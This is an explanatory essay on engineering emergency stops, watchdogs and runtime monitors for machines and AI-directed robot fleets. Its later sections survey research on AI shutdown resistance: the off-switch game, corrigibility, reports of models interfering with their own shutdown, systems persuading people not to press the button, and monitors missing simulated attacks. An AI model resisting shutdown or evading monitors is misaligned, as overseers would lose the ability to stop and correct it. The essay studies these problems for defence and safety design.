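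Finally, only a person should be able to reset an emergency stop. ISO's emergency-stop standard (2006) made manual reset and mechanically latching buttons mandatory. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, adds that the circuit must now detect a change in the reset signal. A reset button that is taped down produces no such change, so it cannot clear the next stop. On an AI-controlled machine, the software must also be unable to trigger the reset. If a robot could clear its own stop over the network, people could not keep it stopped.

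### One press, from button to motor

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the current emergency-stop standard. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop overrides the machine's other functions but must not disable other protection, such as a mechanism that frees trapped people. Some parts may therefore need to stay powered, such as a magnetic clamp that would otherwise drop its load.

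*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) describes a circuit of this kind. When somebody hits the red button, the force of the hand pushes two contacts apart, without relying on a spring. Each contact feeds a separate input of a safety module, a small device dedicated to evaluating such signals. The module cuts the current to two relays, either of which can interrupt the motor's power supply on its own. The motor loses torque, and the machine coasts or brakes to a stop.

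Before the next start, the module checks a readback contact on each relay. A mechanical link ties this contact to the contacts that carry the motor current. If those have welded shut, the readback contact is in the wrong position and the module does not let the machine start. The module thus detects the fault while the other relay still works. In another circuit, a monitoring device checks whether the main motor switch has opened. If it has not, the device trips a circuit breaker further upstream.

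Hauke and colleagues calculate 8.8 dangerous failures per hundred million hours for the circuit with two relays, or about one every 1,300 years of continuous operation. The button and the relays each contribute almost half of this, and the safety module less than 3%. The figure assumes that someone presses each button at least once a year and starts the machine about twice a month, because faults could otherwise accumulate unnoticed. It also covers only random faults in the parts, not installation mistakes such as an electrician wiring the button to the wrong machine.

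ISO also requires that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. This is easy to achieve for a saw but much harder for a fleet, as the stationary robotaxis in Wuhan showed. The designer has to weigh the consequences in advance, because a warehouse picker may have only half a second to act. By default each button stops the whole machine, but a designer may choose a smaller area if stopping linked machines would create new hazards. The choice depends partly on what people can see from the button, so one in aisle 7 of the warehouse might stop only the robots visible from there.

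The standard treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and sensors, not a replacement, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and a person pinned under a robot may be unable to do either.

With a humanoid, the last link of this chain has no safety rating. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, set up a work cell at Siemens for a small two-legged robot that moved cubes. They used safety-rated components for the emergency stop, the light curtain across the open side, and the controller that issued the stop command. But the robot would fall without power, so it had to stop and remain standing using its own balancing software. That software ran on a computer without a safety rating, and Ding and colleagues had no failure rate for this part of the system. Engineers can certify all of a comparable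 Siemens circuit for ordinary machines because it ends in two relays that cut the power.

### Permission to move that expires

A stop button is useless if nobody presses it. A watchdog timer covers that case by letting the device move for only a short time after each signal the timer receives. If no new signal arrives in that time, the device stops.

*Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) describes a driverless tractor whose on-board computer must restart a timer at least every 128 milliseconds to keep control. The tractor already had a seat switch that halted it when nobody was sitting there, and the engineers added the timer to imitate that switch. When the timer runs out, control returns to the pedals, and the tractor halts if no foot is on them. The software lets the timer run out if one of its critical modules fails,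 and an operator at a remote console can also withdraw the computer's permission to drive.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) recommends a watchdog on the motor controller board itself, because software alone is not enough when the connection fails. The researchers' robots shut down their motors after one second without a command. Their operators also had to hold down a button to move a robot, so letting go stopped it right away. A shorter time limit reduces how far a robot travels before its motors shut down. At 1.5 metres per second, it covers 1.5 metres in one second but only 19 centimetres in 128 milliseconds. The vehicle in *ZeloS* has watchdogs in both directions. The main computer stops all the drives if one stops communicating, and each drive stops by itself if it loses contact with the main computer.

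A crashed program can still keep the timer from running out if a separate routine sends the signal. Designers can make this less likely by requiring the answer to a small calculation that is correct only if every critical module has run.

For an AI system, it matters more who issues the permission. If the AI software renews its own permission, the timer will catch crashes and little else. If a supervisor or a separate computer renews it, either one can also stop a system that is running perfectly but doing the wrong thing. With a human supervisor, the weak point is attention, because people soon learn to press a renewal button without looking.

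### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime assurance goes further than a watchdog by checking what the controller is about to do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known form, the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified safety controller is ready to take over and a monitor determines when to switch. In 2017, the American standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 to apply runtime assurance to aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

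The idea is older than modern AI. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller for efficient flight and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one switching rule. The monitor calculates whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller kept command for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If so, the complex controller may continue. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor runs this check every 0.1 seconds. At one metre per second, the robot covers 0.1 metres in the next interval and then needs 0.63 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to braking as soon as it measures less than 0.73 metres of free space ahead. The monitor needs a distance sensor and a few lines of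 arithmetic, which engineers can check exhaustively.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the safety controller, but not the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this makes the arrangement particularly suitable for large general-purpose models, which can help control a machine without every safety claim depending on their being correct. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use, so they cannot simply reuse a warehouse robot's monitor on a drone.

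For some machines, it is hard to build a safety controller that can be proven safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace that proof. In essence, the machine accepts a new command only if a fallback that has passed the check will still be available afterwards. They prove that the method is safe and apply it to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, which did not collide even though their neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

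Such proofs cover only what the engineers included in their model of the machine and its surroundings. The warehouse robot's monitor measures free space in front of the robot near the floor, so it cannot detect the picker leaning out above the beam, the hot cup in the gripper or the wrong address in the delivery order. It also depends on accurate measurements, and a false sensor reading would make it respond wrongly, as happened with MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX.

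*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a computer crash also takes down the monitor and the safety controller, no protection remains, which is a reason to run them on separate hardware with a watchdog. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of learned components tend to fail together, so a second neural network is a poor monitor for the first. It recommends different algorithms or sensors, and it checks perception, where many of the errors arise, instead of the steering commands.

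Some developers may want to use AI in the stop function, for example to recognise people whom a laser scanner misses. DGUV notes that the latest edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI software. The standard also excludes complex components from its class of well-tried parts. Until there are accepted methods for AI software, a learned detector can trigger stops in addition to the scanner's, but it should not be able to cancel any.

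### How often the stop will fail

Suppose a stop channel develops undetected dangerous faults at an average rate λ of one per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. A technician tests the channel every τ hours and repairs any fault. At time t after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is about λt, which rises steadily from zero to λτ. The average over the interval, λτ/2, is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the stop does not work when somebody needs it.

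A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the result is 0.0044, or one failure in about 230 attempts. Monthly tests, every 730 hours, reduce it to 0.00037, or one in about 2,700. The hardware is the same, so the improvement comes only from finding faults sooner.

A second channel appears to help far more. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are dead is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λτ)²/3. With yearly tests that is 0.000026. But damp, a voltage surge or one careless technician can disable both channels together. If a share β of all failures has such a common cause, the formula that Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use in their teaching material gives

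((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00044. The total is 0.00046, and about 95% of it comes from the common cause. Two channels with yearly tests are slightly worse than one channel with monthly tests. A third channel of the same type would hardly help. If separate cable routes and relays from different makers cut β to 2%, the total would fall to 0.00011.

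Repairs can undo the benefit. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a company disconnects both channels for a month whenever one needs repair, but keeps the machine running. This adds 0.0015 to the average, more than fifty times the figure for two independent channels. Disconnecting both channels adds nothing if the machine stays off until the repair is complete.

These calculations assume that tests find every fault, but real tests miss some. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group for functional safety, examines a system that shuts valves when the pressure in a plant gets too high. If the yearly tests find every hidden fault, the system reduces the risk by a factor of 717. If they find only 90% of the hidden faults in the pressure sensors, 98% of those in the electronics and 85% of those in the valves, the factor falls to 295. The valve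 test misses internal leaks, for example, because the technician checks that the valve moves but not that it seals.

The valves account for about 80% of the remaining probability of failure, and the electronics for less than 0.1%. A manufacturer that advertises the quality of the computer in its stop system may therefore be describing the part that contributes least to the risk of failure. On a robot, the brakes and power switches deserve the closest attention.

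Suppose the yearly test of the single channel finds 85% of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years. The average rises from 0.0044 to 0.0103, just over the one failure in 100 that the warehouse company assumed for its scanner and brakes. Running the same test monthly lowers the average only to 0.0069, because repeating the test doesn't reveal faults it cannot detect. The company would do better to improve the test, for instance by measuring the braking distance with a full load.

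A probability of failure per demand suits a stop that people need less than once a year. Machinery standards are generally written for more frequent use and count dangerous failures per hour instead, as Hauke and colleagues did. The two figures are not interchangeable, so a regulator that sets a limit has to specify which one it means.

### Pressing the button 2,995 times

An inspector who does not trust the failure rates can test the stop directly. Suppose the requirement is 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, the level that American rules set for systems that destroy stray rockets. As with the 3/n rule, the inspector needs enough trials to bring the chance of an unbroken run of successes, here 0.999ⁿ, down to 5%:

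n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The inspector needs 2,995 trials if none fail, or about 4,740 in total if one does. A repair, such as a software update, restarts the count.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that a constant probability of failure per trial is a suitable model for the software in a safety function, while the average probability of failure over a test interval is aimed mainly at hardware, which can fail between tests. Even for software, pressing the off-switch three thousand times on an idle robot in a workshop provides little evidence about whether it will work on a loaded robot with a low battery and a crowded radio channel. For hardware, those tests also provide no evidence about how eleven months of dust will affect the contacts.

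A fleet can collect the evidence through routine testing. If staff test the stop on each of fifty robots at the start of every working day, they reach 2,995 trials within sixty working days. Testing daily instead of yearly also cuts the average probability of failure to about 0.00001 per channel for faults that the test can detect.

### How far away people must be

Even an off-switch that never fails can stop a machine too late to prevent injury. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, gives the minimum distance between the device and the hazard as S = KT + C. K is a person's approach speed, usually 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the device detects them.

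If the machine stops 0.5 seconds after detection, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. A light curtain with widely spaced beams may detect a body but miss an outstretched arm. The traditional allowance for this is 0.85 metres, so the curtain would have to stand 1.65 metres from the moving parts. Every additional tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres, so worn brakes or a slow radio link can make a layout unsafe even though all the equipment still works. An inspector should measure the stopping time, T, on the actual machine at intervals rather than rely on the figure in the manual.

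The formula assumes a stationary hazard, but a mobile robot keeps moving towards the person until it stops. At one metre per second, the warehouse robot takes 0.97 seconds to react and brake, and travels 0.63 metres in that time. Someone walking towards it covers 1.55 metres in the same time, so the robot and the person must be almost 2.2 metres apart when the scanner responds, before any allowance is added, compared with 0.63 metres if the person stands still.

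### Failing to stop and stopping needlessly

Engineers can almost always make a stop more certain by making it more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. The figures below show this trade-off for different arrangements of channels. They assume yearly tests, the same failure rate as before and one false alarm per channel every ten years, and they leave out common-cause failures.

| Arrangement | Chance that the stop fails when needed | Needless stops per year |
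|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.1 |
| Two channels, either can stop the machine | 0.00003 | 0.2 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.0088 | Close to 0 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.00008 | Close to 0 |

Requiring two channels to agree makes the stop twice as likely to fail as a single channel. Three channels with a majority vote do well at both stopping the machine and avoiding false alarms, which is why chemical plants often use them for sensors. If 10% of failures are common-cause, the probability of failing to stop is near 0.0005 both for three channels with a majority vote and for two channels when either can stop the machine. The third channel then mainly reduces false alarms, and a company has to decide whether that is worth the extra equipment.

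Watchdogs involve the same choice. Suppose a robot receives a message every 50 milliseconds and the radio loses 1% of them at random. If the robot stops after two missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about seven times an hour. If it stops after three, it will do so about once in 14 hours, and after four, about once in two months. Each extra missing message that the designer tolerates delays the stop by 50 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels five centimetres. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when the robot is behind a metal rack, so the designer has to measure them on site.

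A needless stop is little more than a nuisance on a machine tool, but it creates a hazard for a robotaxi in the fast lane or a humanoid on a staircase, so stopping is not always the safer choice. False alarms also weaken protection because workers who have to restart a machine every hour begin to look for ways round the sensor. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function.

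More precise switching is the better remedy where possible. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller passes limited information to the complex controller, which reduces unnecessary takeovers. Information flows only from the verified part to the unverified one, so a faulty neural network cannot pass false information to the monitor. Sending information the other way would need much more care.

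### Stopping by radio

A wired stop button halts a robot when someone presses it or when the wire breaks, because both cut the current. But a cable to a moving robot is rarely practical. If the robot instead relies on a radio receiver that waits for a stop message, it keeps running when the battery in the supervisor's transmitter dies, just as it does when the supervisor sees no reason to stop it.

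The solution is to transmit permission to operate continuously and have the device stop when the transmission ends. In the work cell at Siemens, Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that adds a sequence number, a time limit and a checksum to each message. The receiver can then detect lost, repeated, late and damaged messages, even if the radio equipment in between has no safety rating. If communication fails, the robot goes to a balanced standstill.

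The hardware can be cheap. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (*Athena*, 2025) used about €83 in materials to build a wireless emergency stop for a tracked rescue robot whose own materials cost almost €60,000. They published the design for others to use. A certified product for public roads would cost much more, mostly because of testing and documentation.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. It can block a stop message, and the supervisor may not find out until the robot fails to stop. A robot that needs a continuous permission signal to keep running will stop when the signal is jammed. That is much safer on a factory floor, but it lets anyone with a jammer halt the machines. Adding a second radio on another frequency band or hopping between frequencies makes jamming harder, but both add cost, and a strong transmitter nearby can still overpower them.

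A drone or a fast car needs a programmed fallback, such as return-to-home, for when it loses its signal. Where possible, this fallback should not rely on satellite positioning, which criminals and armies also jam. If the machine cannot reach a safe state by itself, it should not operate where it is likely to lose its signal.

### The off-switch as a target

Anyone who can operate a remote off-switch can stop the machine it controls. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland stopped about 20 trains by broadcasting the radio signal that triggers emergency braking. The signal was an unauthenticated sequence of tones, so inexpensive equipment was enough to send it. Nobody was hurt, but a similar attack on a robotaxi fleet during rush hour could deliberately reproduce the Wuhan stoppage.

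Attackers can also try to keep a machine running. In 2017, malware known as Triton infected the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers could have used it to disable the automatic shutdown and then cause an accident. Instead the plant shut down, apparently because a check between duplicate processors found a mismatch.

Machinery standards offer limited help with security. ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security, although it acknowledges that security can affect safety functions and refers to other documents. It does require designers to limit remote access so that nobody can endanger unseen people in the hazard zone. The checksum in an industrial safety protocol detects accidental damage to a message, but an attacker who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum for a forged message.

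Authentication makes it harder for an attacker to forge messages to the robot. The sender and the robot share a secret key, which the sender uses to add a code to each message. With a 32-bit code, a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding. An attacker who sends twenty guesses a second would need almost seven years on average, compared with less than an hour for a 16-bit code. The code must also cover the sequence number, or the attacker could record an earlier permission to move and replay it while the supervisor is trying to stop the robot.

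The computing time for such a code is negligible, but managing the keys is expensive because staff have to issue, renew and revoke them for every vehicle. If a key expires by mistake, the robot must either ignore a real stop command or halt without cause. It should halt, under the principle that silence means stop, so a clerical error could immobilise the fleet.

The designer can also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. A remote channel that can stop a robot but never restart it or raise its speed gives an attacker fewer options, though the company then has to send somebody to each robot after a false alarm. If each district has its own key, a thief with one key can't halt the whole fleet. Requiring two people to approve a city-wide stop protects against a rogue employee, but if the second approval takes a minute, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres while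 it waits. A reasonable design lets one person stop a single car or district at once and requires a second approval only for larger areas.

None of this should apply to the emergency stop button on the machine itself, which must work for anyone, including a passer-by who has no password. A prankster who presses the button on a pavement robot can usually do no more than delay a delivery. A button on the outside of a robotaxi would let a stranger trap a passenger at night, so the button should be inside the car. Firefighters still need a code to move a car that is blocking them. Thousands of people will know that code and it will eventually leak, so it should only allow someone to move one car to the roadside at walking speed.

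## Switching off systems that learn, plan or run on remote computers

Unlike a relay, an AI system that plans its actions to reach a goal might resist being switched off, because it usually cannot reach the goal once it is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. If the machine can foresee that somebody may switch it off on the way, disabling its off-switch becomes a step towards delivering the coffee, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) finds this evidence limited, because the most comprehensive study covered a single harmless task and clearer instructions largely removed the behaviour.

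One response is to put the off-switch where the system cannot affect it. Another, which researchers have worked on for more than a decade, is to design the system so that it has no incentive to resist being switched off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a human and a robot that can disable its own off-switch. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Its objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

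Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human never errs, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which yields an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

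People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. With equal stakes, a robot that assigns a probability p of at least one half to the action being good should wait only if e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure would therefore defer only to a human who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. The incentive to defer is weakest when the system is confident, even if it is wrong and people most need to stop it.

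A fixed error rate is a simplification. In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other patterns of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accepted that a machine should not always defer to people. In their example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

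A designer could strengthen a robot's incentive to let people switch it off by making it less certain about what they want, but this also makes the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from, so deference may reduce usefulness most in complex systems, where it is also most important.

### What the game assumes

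The result assumes, among other things, that asking a human does no harm. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, so asking is worthwhile only if the harm it causes is less than 3. In San Francisco, robotaxis blocked the road when they stopped at dark intersections to ask.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it and found that an assistant can do better by not deferring even to a perfectly rational human. In their example, someone wants to delete files on a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code, either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

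| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because legacy code can do little damage and asking about it wastes good opportunities. Telling the human everything would restore the assistant's incentive to defer, but Garber and colleagues show that telling the human only somewhat more can make the assistant defer less. A company therefore cannot assume that adding a camera view to its supervisors' screens will improve deference.

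Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the robot can rely on the answer. Suppose an assistant is considering a hotel booking whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because it avoids the one case in ten in which the user dislikes the hotel. If a noisy microphone reverses the user's answer with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, which is less than booking at once when m exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or is unsure that it will process new information correctly, may rationally decline to learn the user's preferences.

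According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. A system that ignores its uncertainty and acts only on its best estimate of what people want therefore risks disabling the switch.

The biggest assumption is that the robot is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a system is an unsolved problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will by default treat their goals as settled, which would remove the uncertainty that makes deference worthwhile. The paper offers no proof and acknowledges rival views, including AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference during training could make that deference stable.

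### Interruptions that bias learning

A system can also learn to avoid shutdown without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting indoors. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the company wanted it outside whenever the weather was dry. A robot might learn to disable its shutdown button by the same process.

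Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For a′, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

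Ignoring later rewards and the discount, Q-learning values the warehouse robot's position just after it steps outside at 1, the reward for carrying the box, because it leaves out the interruptions. Sarsa averages the rewards from trips on which the robot carried a box and trips on which a worker stopped it, which gives 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the bias disappears over time under Q-learning but not under Sarsa. Their simple fix for Sarsa is to update the estimate with the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

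The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it cannot do if interruptions always succeed. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the learning robot ignore the button at random, with a probability that falls towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, this probability is 1/√n after n visits to a situation, so the robot would still ignore one press in a hundred after 10,000 visits. That is tolerable in a simulator, but an emergency stop on a real robot has to work on the first press. A company could let the robot learn in simulation and, once people are nearby, use a hardware stop that always works.

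Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all learning algorithms can be repaired so easily. They are unsure about policy search, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Their safe robot also learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it would not put down its load before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

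### Why indifference is hard to build

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off. They set out five requirements for the simpler problem of a shutdown button. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button. It should not try to stop people from pressing the button, and it should not try to get the button pressed. Any new system it builds should also obey the button. The system should otherwise do its normal work well.

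Adding a reward for shutting down does not achieve this. Suppose a system expects 10 from its normal work. If shutdown is worth 3, it gains by preventing the press. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The obvious remedy is to make both outcomes equally good. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed an AI that does not care whether someone destroys it, and Soares and colleagues analysed a version in which the system receives compensation when somebody presses the button. The compensation is

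f = E[normal value, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown value, if somebody presses],

where E means the expected value. With the figures above, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so the system expects 10 either way and would not pay anything to change the chance of a press.

This solution fails in a way that is particularly dangerous for machinery. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that writes the control software for heavy machines on a building site. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button would lower the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.9, while leaving this feature out would make a shutdown disastrous, lowering its value from 3 to −50. With the feature, the system's expected value is 9.9 whether or not somebody presses the button. Without it, the compensation for a shutdown rises to 60, so the expected value is 10 either way. The system would therefore leave the feature out for any gain,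 however small, no matter how dangerous a shutdown became.

The compensation also rewards a form of manipulation in which the system arranges its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected value of only watching is 5. The system could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the compensation would make a press worth 10 as well. Building the arm therefore raises the system's expected value from 5 to 10.

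Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutting down. If the system on the building site stops controlling its machines at once, it may endanger people nearby. But if it first takes down half-built structures, part of it has to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal met all five requirements.

### Newer theory and its price

Work from 2025 suggests why the requirements are hard to meet together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across a class of decision problems in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or tamper with its reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method for altering any goal so that the system accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it, and extends the method to new agents that the system creates. Both papers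 can be right only if the impossibility proof does not cover the altered goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a separate theorem about agents whose preferences and choices satisfy six conditions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. He compares this to his dog, which would rather keep whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply. Thorstad is disputing the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and his objection shows that this claim needs further premises. It does not assure a warehouse operator that a particular model has the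 preferences his reply depends on.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Researchers tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to choose the game's length at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever length they got. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose the shorter game about half the time even when it could collect far more coins in the longer one. Similarly, a delivery robot trained this way might recharge its battery only half the times it should.

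Conitzer explores the opposite idea, a system whose main goal is to be shut down and which does useful work only while it cannot achieve that. The developer puts the system in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off-switch just outside, so that any capability that would worry the developer should also let the system reach the switch. For example, visiting a certain public website could trigger the shutdown, so a system that gained unrestricted internet access would immediately turn itself off. Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might cause damage on its way to the switch, or the developer might respond to each shutdown by restarting it in a stronger enclosure. People might also come to depend on a system that later escapes and shuts itself down. If it were directing a fleet of robots, every robot would lose its controller without warning.

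None of these proposals defines a property that an inspector can check on a commercial model today, so the stop must not depend on the model's compliance. A model that complies is still useful, because it can put down a load or park before the power goes off. But the company should leave this compliance out when it calculates the probability of failure on demand.

Even when the stop is independent of the model, a person or device still has to trigger it. Soares and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable system could try to persuade the programmers not to press the button. A monitor that measures speed and distance with its own sensors is less vulnerable to such persuasion than a supervisor who relies on the model's reports.

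### Six layers at which people can stop a fleet

Many AI systems run in data centres far from the machines they direct. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. People can intervene at several layers, but intervening at any one of them leaves something running.

Suppose a language model in a data centre plans the work of fifty warehouse robots, and a small computer on each robot steers it along the planned route. The warehouse company rents the model from a provider.

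| Layer | What people do | What they leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Model computation | Stop the servers that run the model | Robots on their last routes, and any copy of the model elsewhere |
| Session | End one agent's task | Commands already sent, and every other session |
| Credentials | Revoke the keys that authorise the agent's commands | Commands already accepted, and access through any key that nobody revoked |
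| Network | Disconnect the warehouse | The model, and each robot's onboard software |
| Device | Trigger a robot's own stop circuit | The model and the other 49 robots |
| Power | Disconnect a robot's battery | The model and the other robots, as well as any movement that momentum or gravity continues |

Stopping the model, ending its session, revoking its keys or cutting the network only prevents new instructions, so a robot can still carry out those it already has. If it moves at one metre per second and its current route takes another 30 seconds, it can travel 30 metres after the servers have shut down. Revoking a key can take even longer to work. If robots check keys only every ten minutes, an agent with a revoked key could keep directing them for up to ten minutes, and each could travel 600 metres in that time.

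Cutting the network also blocks any stop command sent from outside. The company should first command a controlled stop, then revoke the keys and only then disconnect, unless the robots already stop when they lose contact, as they would with a watchdog. Cutting the electricity to the data centre shuts down the model, but the robots run on batteries and keep moving.

Shutting down at a broader layer also affects people who have nothing to do with the fault. If the provider stops all the servers that run the model, a hospital that uses the same model to direct its delivery carts can no longer use them. Ending a single session avoids this, but the provider must know which session is directing the dangerous robot.

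In this arrangement, the provider controls the servers and sessions, the warehouse company controls the robots, their batteries and the local network, and each may hold some of the keys. Because neither company can reach every layer, their contract should state who acts at each layer and how quickly. The warehouse company should also be able to make its robots safe without the provider, because the robots will be moving among its staff while it tries to contact the provider.

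Every device needs a local fallback that brings it to a safe state without remote help, such as a brake that engages when permission to move expires. If the remote model can send software updates to the robots, a faulty update could remove the fallback from all of them at once, so the model's keys should not give it access to the fallback.

The fallback makes shutdowns at the remote layers less risky. A provider that knows every connected robot will stop safely can shut down a suspicious model within seconds. Otherwise, it has good reason to hesitate, because the shutdown could leave machines standing on roads, as the stoppage in Wuhan did.

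### How far the available products reach

OpenAI's revised emergency procedure acts on the model's computation. According to Axios, an automated monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

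Half an hour may be quick enough to contain an intrusion that takes days to develop, but a delivery robot moving at six kilometres an hour travels three kilometres in that time. The procedure also starts only if the monitor detects something. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught 8 in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so these figures do not give the detection rate in ordinary use, but they are far below what engineers accept for a safety function.

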